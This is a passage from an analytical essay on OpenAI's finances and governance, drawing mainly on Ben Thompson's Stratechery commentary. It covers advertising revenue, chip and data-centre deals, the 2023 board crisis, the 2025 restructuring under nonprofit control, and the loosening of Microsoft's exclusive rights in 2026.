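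The amount per person is still small. Spread over about 1.1 billion nonpaying users, $3 billion is roughly $2.70 each a year. One subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much as almost ninety nonpaying users. Digiday reports that OpenAI wants $100 billion from advertising by 2030, which would require about $90 from each nonpaying user if the audience stayed the same size. Thompson seems right that the ads work for some advertisers, but they bring in far less than ChatGPT costs.

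### The chip deals and the IBM comparison

OpenAI committed to enormous spending before it sold any ads. In autumn 2025, alongside its Stargate data centres, it announced that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in the company and that it would acquire 10 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia's chips. The industry measures these deals by the electricity the chips need. OpenAI then agreed to buy 6 gigawatts' worth from AMD, which put the cost at tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt.

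AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The warrants covered up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. OpenAI would receive the warrants in stages as it put the chips to use, and could exercise them only if AMD's share price also rose.

Thompson compared OpenAI's chip deals to the early history of the personal computer. IBM had chosen Intel's processor but didn't want to depend on one supplier, so it made Intel license the design to AMD. IBM could insist on this because it was bringing Intel so many customers. Thompson thought ChatGPT's users gave OpenAI similar power over Nvidia. In the PC industry, though, Microsoft gained more than either chipmaker because it controlled the operating system, and he thought OpenAI wanted the same position.

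One weakness of the comparison is that IBM's customers were paying for computers, while most of ChatGPT's users were paying nothing. AMD also offered OpenAI a tenth of the company to win the order, which could be a sign of OpenAI's power or of a supplier helping to finance its own customer. Evans found it funny that OpenAI was, at least in theory, getting cash from Nvidia that came from OpenAI's rivals and using some of it to build up Nvidia's rivals. A second supplier also offers limited protection because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips for both Nvidia and AMD, as Thompson acknowledged.

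Thompson asked Altman who would pay for the deals, which the Financial Times had valued at about a trillion dollars. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," Altman said. He added that OpenAI would help its partners with financing until the revenue arrived.

### From a useful bubble to no bubble

In October 2025 Thompson thought AI had "obviously crossed the line into bubble territory". He meant this only partly as a criticism, since a bubble can leave something useful behind after the companies that built it go bankrupt. He didn't expect the chips to last, but new power stations could be useful for fifty years.

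Thompson also thought OpenAI was the main beneficiary. Shares in Oracle and AMD had jumped when the companies announced deals with it, which Altman called "a little silly". Thompson expected OpenAI's place at the centre of the expansion to keep attracting money "at least until the bubble bursts".

Five months later he changed his mind, arguing in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) that demand for computing had become real and far exceeded supply. The first version of ChatGPT produced an answer directly, but OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, reasoned at length first, which took much more computing. By December 2025, Claude Code and Codex could work for hours, calling a model repeatedly and checking the results with other software.

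One person can direct several such agents, so demand no longer depends on persuading large numbers of people to use AI more. Companies will also pay for agents that make their workers more productive, because they pay those workers' wages. Thompson therefore saw the spending on data centres as an attempt to catch up with demand. He recognised the irony, because he had long said that the time to worry about a bubble was when people stopped worrying about one.

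In his new argument, Thompson gave less weight to ChatGPT's consumers. He wrote that OpenAI could never have expected more than a small percentage of them to subscribe, so it needed advertising, but that advertising "won't be enough to pay the bills". He thought Anthropic had been right to concentrate on businesses. Three months earlier, he had presented advertising as the reason to be more optimistic about OpenAI than about Nvidia.

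### The opportunity cost of compute

The same chip shortage strengthened O'Laughlin's claim that reasoning models had ended the era of Aggregation Theory. He thought money was the only practical limit on how much a model could improve. In his April 2026 reply, Thompson called the point about limited computing important but disagreed about the kind of cost involved.

Thompson explained the difference between fixed and marginal costs with an imaginary factory. It costs $1,000 to build, and each widget costs another $10 to make, which is the marginal cost. The owner will keep making widgets at any price above $10, because each sale brings in more than the widget cost to make, even if the profit never covers the original $1,000. AI has very little marginal cost, Thompson argued, because the product is digital and electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do. The owner of AI chips therefore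 only has to decide what to use them for.

Microsoft had recently chosen to use many of its new AI chips for its own products and research rather than for its cloud business, Azure. Azure had grown more slowly than investors expected, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told them that growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. The business Azure lost was the opportunity cost of using the chips internally.

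Thompson's distinction is sound, but it matters less to OpenAI during a shortage, when serving more free users still leaves less capacity for other uses. He also expected Anthropic to pay a high price for extra capacity, which would turn the opportunity cost into an ordinary expense. He believed supply would eventually catch up and make it possible to serve everyone again, but wrote that this felt "further away than ever".

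OpenAI told investors that month that it had an advantage over Anthropic because it had bought computing earlier. Thompson doubted this, arguing that the company with the most compelling products would attract users, whose money would pay for the chips. He also noted that Anthropic had already secured a large supply of Google's TPUs. OpenAI would therefore need better products as well as more computing. But he then asked whether supply might matter most, if more computing is what makes products better, and left the question open.

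Thompson was clearer about the risk to ChatGPT, which was that OpenAI would be tempted to move more and more chips to agents for businesses, possibly at the expense of the consumer market it dominated. Meta already had a large advertising business and no cloud customers to serve, so it had "nothing to lose and everything to gain". This helps explain why he warned Meta in September against pursuing business customers, who would compete for the same chips.

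By the end of November, OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its plans, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Even at the Cyber Monday pace, advertising would supply only about 6% of that. OpenAI said its enterprise revenue pace had doubled in the third quarter. But it lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the year. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last a little under three years at that rate.

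## Stargate, Microsoft and the end of nonprofit control

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing when ChatGPT came out. It had become a partner in 2019 and went on to invest $13 billion, partly as credit for its Azure cloud. In exchange, OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft, which built it into Windows, Office and the search engine Bing.

### How Microsoft kept OpenAI's prices low

At DevDay in November 2023, OpenAI cut the price of its newest model by two thirds for the text developers sent and by half for the text they received. Thompson wrote on Stratechery that these prices depended on Microsoft's ability to build data centres. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had recently told investors that ChatGPT, Bing and Microsoft's Copilot assistants shared the same model, so the company could spread the cost of training and running it over many products.

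Thompson thought no other cloud company could do this for OpenAI. A company that only rents out chips takes a risk if it buys them before customers need them, but Microsoft could expect to use the chips for its own products. So it could afford to "invest ahead of usage", which lowered prices for developers.

But both companies were now selling AI to the same people. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into Bing in February 2023, hoping to take searches from Google. Thompson warned in Stratechery the next month that Bing might gain less of the market than Microsoft hoped, because ChatGPT was already better known and, in his view, better to use. He thought the companies might still cooperate more than they competed, since they were "joined at the hip".

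Thompson was right about which product mattered. Altman told Stratechery in March 2025 that AI models were replacing Google for a lot of people. He admitted that even when Bing relaunched, he had "some hope" that OpenAI, rather than Microsoft, would be the company to disrupt Google. Neither man gave Bing's share of searches, so Altman's comments are better evidence of ChatGPT's success than of how far Bing fell short.

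Thompson's hope for cooperation was less fully realized. By January 2025 he was writing that the partners had misaligned goals and expectations, according to a weekly summary by Andrew Sharp, who co-hosts a podcast with Thompson. But the first serious threat to the partnership had come from OpenAI's board.

### The board dismisses Altman

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They replaced him over the weekend with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft with some of their colleagues.

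*OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, Thompson's response in Stratechery, traces the crisis to how OpenAI had paid for its computing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Co-founder Elon Musk stopped funding it in 2018 after failing to take it over, and Altman then created a subsidiary that could raise money and pay investors a limited profit. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission of safe and beneficial AGI ahead of profit and warned investors that the company "may never make a profit".

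Thompson accepted that the board was "in fact doing its job". The directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, and they were entitled to remove Altman if they thought he was failing the mission. But Thompson objected to the structure, which made OpenAI "a fundamentally unstable entity to make deals with". Microsoft had staked much of its future on a partner whose board didn't have to consider Microsoft's interests. Thompson admitted he had missed this in his earlier analysis of the partnership.

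Thompson also thought the board had much less power than it appeared to. He concluded that the directors "had no leverage" because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent. OpenAI needed vast amounts of computing but had barred itself from an ordinary venture capital deal, so it had given Microsoft rights to its technology in return for Azure credits. Microsoft could now hire OpenAI's staff and carry on with the same models. By trying to protect its mission, the nonprofit seemed about to hand its work to one of the world's largest for-profit companies.

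Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI had also worried Thompson. In a paragraph he cut from his article on the developer conference, he wrote that making money and answering to shareholders keep "the more messianic impulses in check".

Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Altman was back at OpenAI within days, and the public summary of Thompson's follow-up in Stratechery (2023) described the matter as resolved "for now, anyways". His point about leverage holds up better than his account of Microsoft's gain, because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not stop the staff or Microsoft from siding with him.

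But the crisis is a poor test of whether a nonprofit can run such a company. Thompson himself endorsed a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer, who reported that some directors felt they could not oversee OpenAI because they could not believe what Altman told them. An ordinary company's board might fire a chief executive for the same reason.

When Thompson suggested in March 2025 that the nonprofit had become a millstone, Altman agreed that, knowing what he knew now, "of course we would have set it up differently". He said the founders had expected OpenAI to remain a research lab. Thompson had taken a more cynical view when OpenAI was founded, writing that nonprofit status would help it recruit idealistic researchers who might otherwise work for companies with far more data.

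### Stargate and the end of exclusive supply

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres in the United States, at a White House event with the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle. The venture planned to invest $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Declares Its Hardware Independence (Sort Of) With Stargate Project* lists four investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft joined only as a technology partner.

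The Next Platform attributed the project mainly to the price of renting chips. It estimated that a cloud company could spend $1.5 billion on a data centre with 16,000 of Nvidia's chips and collect $5.3 billion in rent over four years. OpenAI had been paying Microsoft that kind of rent, and it might get better terms just by threatening to build elsewhere.

At the same time, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new capacity contract before turning to a competitor. In a post for subscribers, Thompson called this the end of "the relevant portion of their partnership". The public summary in Stratechery doesn't specify which portion, but he may have meant the arrangement he had described in 2023, when he argued that Microsoft was a uniquely valuable supplier because it built for OpenAI and for itself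 at once. Presumably Microsoft would build only as much as its own products could use, and OpenAI wanted more. In his summary, Sharp calls both companies' choices rational.

Stargate got off to a slow start. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the joint venture had yet to sign a contract and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. By September 2025, OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included other suppliers' projects and nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity (OpenAI, 2025). The largest part was a deal with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2025).

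Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites that April, with more than 9 gigawatts planned by 2029 but only 0.3 gigawatts in operation, all at Abilene, Texas. In June, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported that Abilene had gone offline for days at a time during its first winter and that its third and fourth buildings were late. The second Texas site had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026).

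OpenAI still enlarged its plans. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus is in southern Ohio and the lease runs for 20 years (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Nvidia will back the financing for the first half and be the only chip supplier. In November Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed for its current round of building, including finance from its own suppliers (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*).

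OpenAI still rents most of the hardware it uses. Under the plans announced in 2025, Oracle owns the hardware at five of the seven sites that Epoch AI surveyed, and SoftBank owns it at the other two. OpenAI does have more suppliers than it did in 2023 and can make them compete for its business.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

Investors were less willing to put such sums into a company that capped their profits and answered to a nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education.

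The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

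Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at $135 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Employees and other investors held about 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant for an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit had reportedly held only about 2% before, but it had also been entitled to all profit above the investors' caps, which OpenAI abolished.

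An agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation a special class of shares. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. The company needs the Foundation's consent to change the mission or sell major assets, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

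The agreement is stricter on safety and security, where the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company.

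Nonprofit control formally survived the restructuring, but it became much narrower. The nonprofit, which used to manage the business, now chooses the people who do and can overrule them on safety.

### The case for keeping nonprofit control

*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The statement carries the names of a former OpenAI employee, two lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy organisation Encode AI.

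The signatories base their case on the nonprofit's duty to its legal beneficiaries, the public, most of whom own no shares in OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI created its commercial subsidiary to raise money for the mission, but reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit. If AGI proved both very profitable and very dangerous, directors whose only duty was to the public would decide whether to sell it. The restructuring ended that arrangement. The signatories regret that OpenAI's commercial goals have gone "from means to end".

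They also doubt that the remaining safeguards will work. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. If those directors put the company first, their power to appoint its board would do little for the mission and might mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The duty to consider only the mission doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the public interest may conflict. And the Foundation benefits from rapid growth through its warrant, which could make it reluctant to delay a model.

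Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, argued in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company's success would make the nonprofit's stake more valuable and fund more philanthropy. Taylor's argument addresses a complaint about money, but the critics are mainly concerned with who can overrule the company.

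Thompson and these critics both think legal authority is of little use to a board that lacks the means to exercise it. Thompson emphasised capital, while Not For Private Gain calls for directors without divided loyalties and a safety committee with its own full-time staff. They disagree about the profit motive. Thompson trusts self-interest to align people more reliably than a charter can and thinks shareholders restrain executives, whereas Not For Private Gain argues that shareholders' interests need to be restrained.

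Thompson has the stronger argument about funding. The old board had all the authority the campaign wanted to preserve, used it once and lost within days. But he doesn't address harm to people outside the company. Shareholders have good reason to stop an executive from wasting their money, but much less reason to stop a release that would make them richer while endangering strangers. Thompson partly acknowledged this limit in 2023, when he set aside "philosophical concerns about unconstrained power" because his subject was business.

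### OpenAI's models reach Amazon

The restructuring also came with a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing. Customers who wanted OpenAI's models through an API still had to get them from Azure, but OpenAI could sell other products on any cloud.

OpenAI soon wanted more freedom than this. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which added $100 billion over eight years to a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to index.vn. The two companies then developed Bedrock Managed Agents, which lets businesses run AI agents inside AWS, where many companies already keep their data. Thompson described it as roughly "Codex in AWS".

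Thompson interviewed Altman and the head of AWS, Matt Garman, about the product on a Friday in April and asked how it fitted with Microsoft's exclusive rights. On Sunday he heard that Microsoft was about to announce something and, he told Stratechery readers, wondered whether it would be a lawsuit. On Monday, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had changed their agreement again. The table compares the October terms with those OpenAI (2026) published in April.

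| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models through an API | Only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 | Non-exclusive; runs through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Continue | End |

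Microsoft gave up its position as the only large cloud company that could offer OpenAI's models. Thompson argued that this exclusivity had come to hurt Microsoft, because keeping OpenAI off AWS held back a company it partly owned. Many businesses wanted to use AI on whichever cloud they already had, and Anthropic let them do so. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27% that month. Microsoft also stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resold, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explained.

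Thompson's explanation is convincing because OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had made a similar complaint in an April memo quoted by index.vn, writing that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach". Thompson expected OpenAI to concentrate on AWS from then on, even though Microsoft remained its official primary partner.

### How independent OpenAI has become

OpenAI is freer of Microsoft than it was when the board fired Altman. It can sell its products on any cloud and buy computing from anyone, so Microsoft no longer decides how much computing OpenAI can have. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and a claim on OpenAI's revenue.

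OpenAI gained this freedom by making large commitments to other suppliers. The Oracle contract alone averages more than $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 was running at about $50 billion a year. The Oracle, Azure and AWS contracts total almost $690 billion, not counting the Ohio lease. That is over five times the $130 billion OpenAI reportedly had on its balance sheet. The contracts run for different periods, and OpenAI may be able to renegotiate or abandon parts of its plans. It dropped an expansion at Abilene in early 2026, and Microsoft took the neighbouring capacity instead.

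OpenAI's suppliers also depend on it. Oracle has raised money to build data centres for OpenAI and would have to find other tenants if OpenAI could not pay. OpenAI is better described as diversified than independent, because it no longer relies on one partner but does need continued growth and investors who believe in it.

OpenAI may soon seek those investors on the stock market. In June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, it said it had filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Thompson had wanted OpenAI to answer to shareholders. But if the Foundation keeps its special shares, people who buy the stock will have no say in appointing directors, and those directors will have to disregard shareholders' profits on questions of safety.
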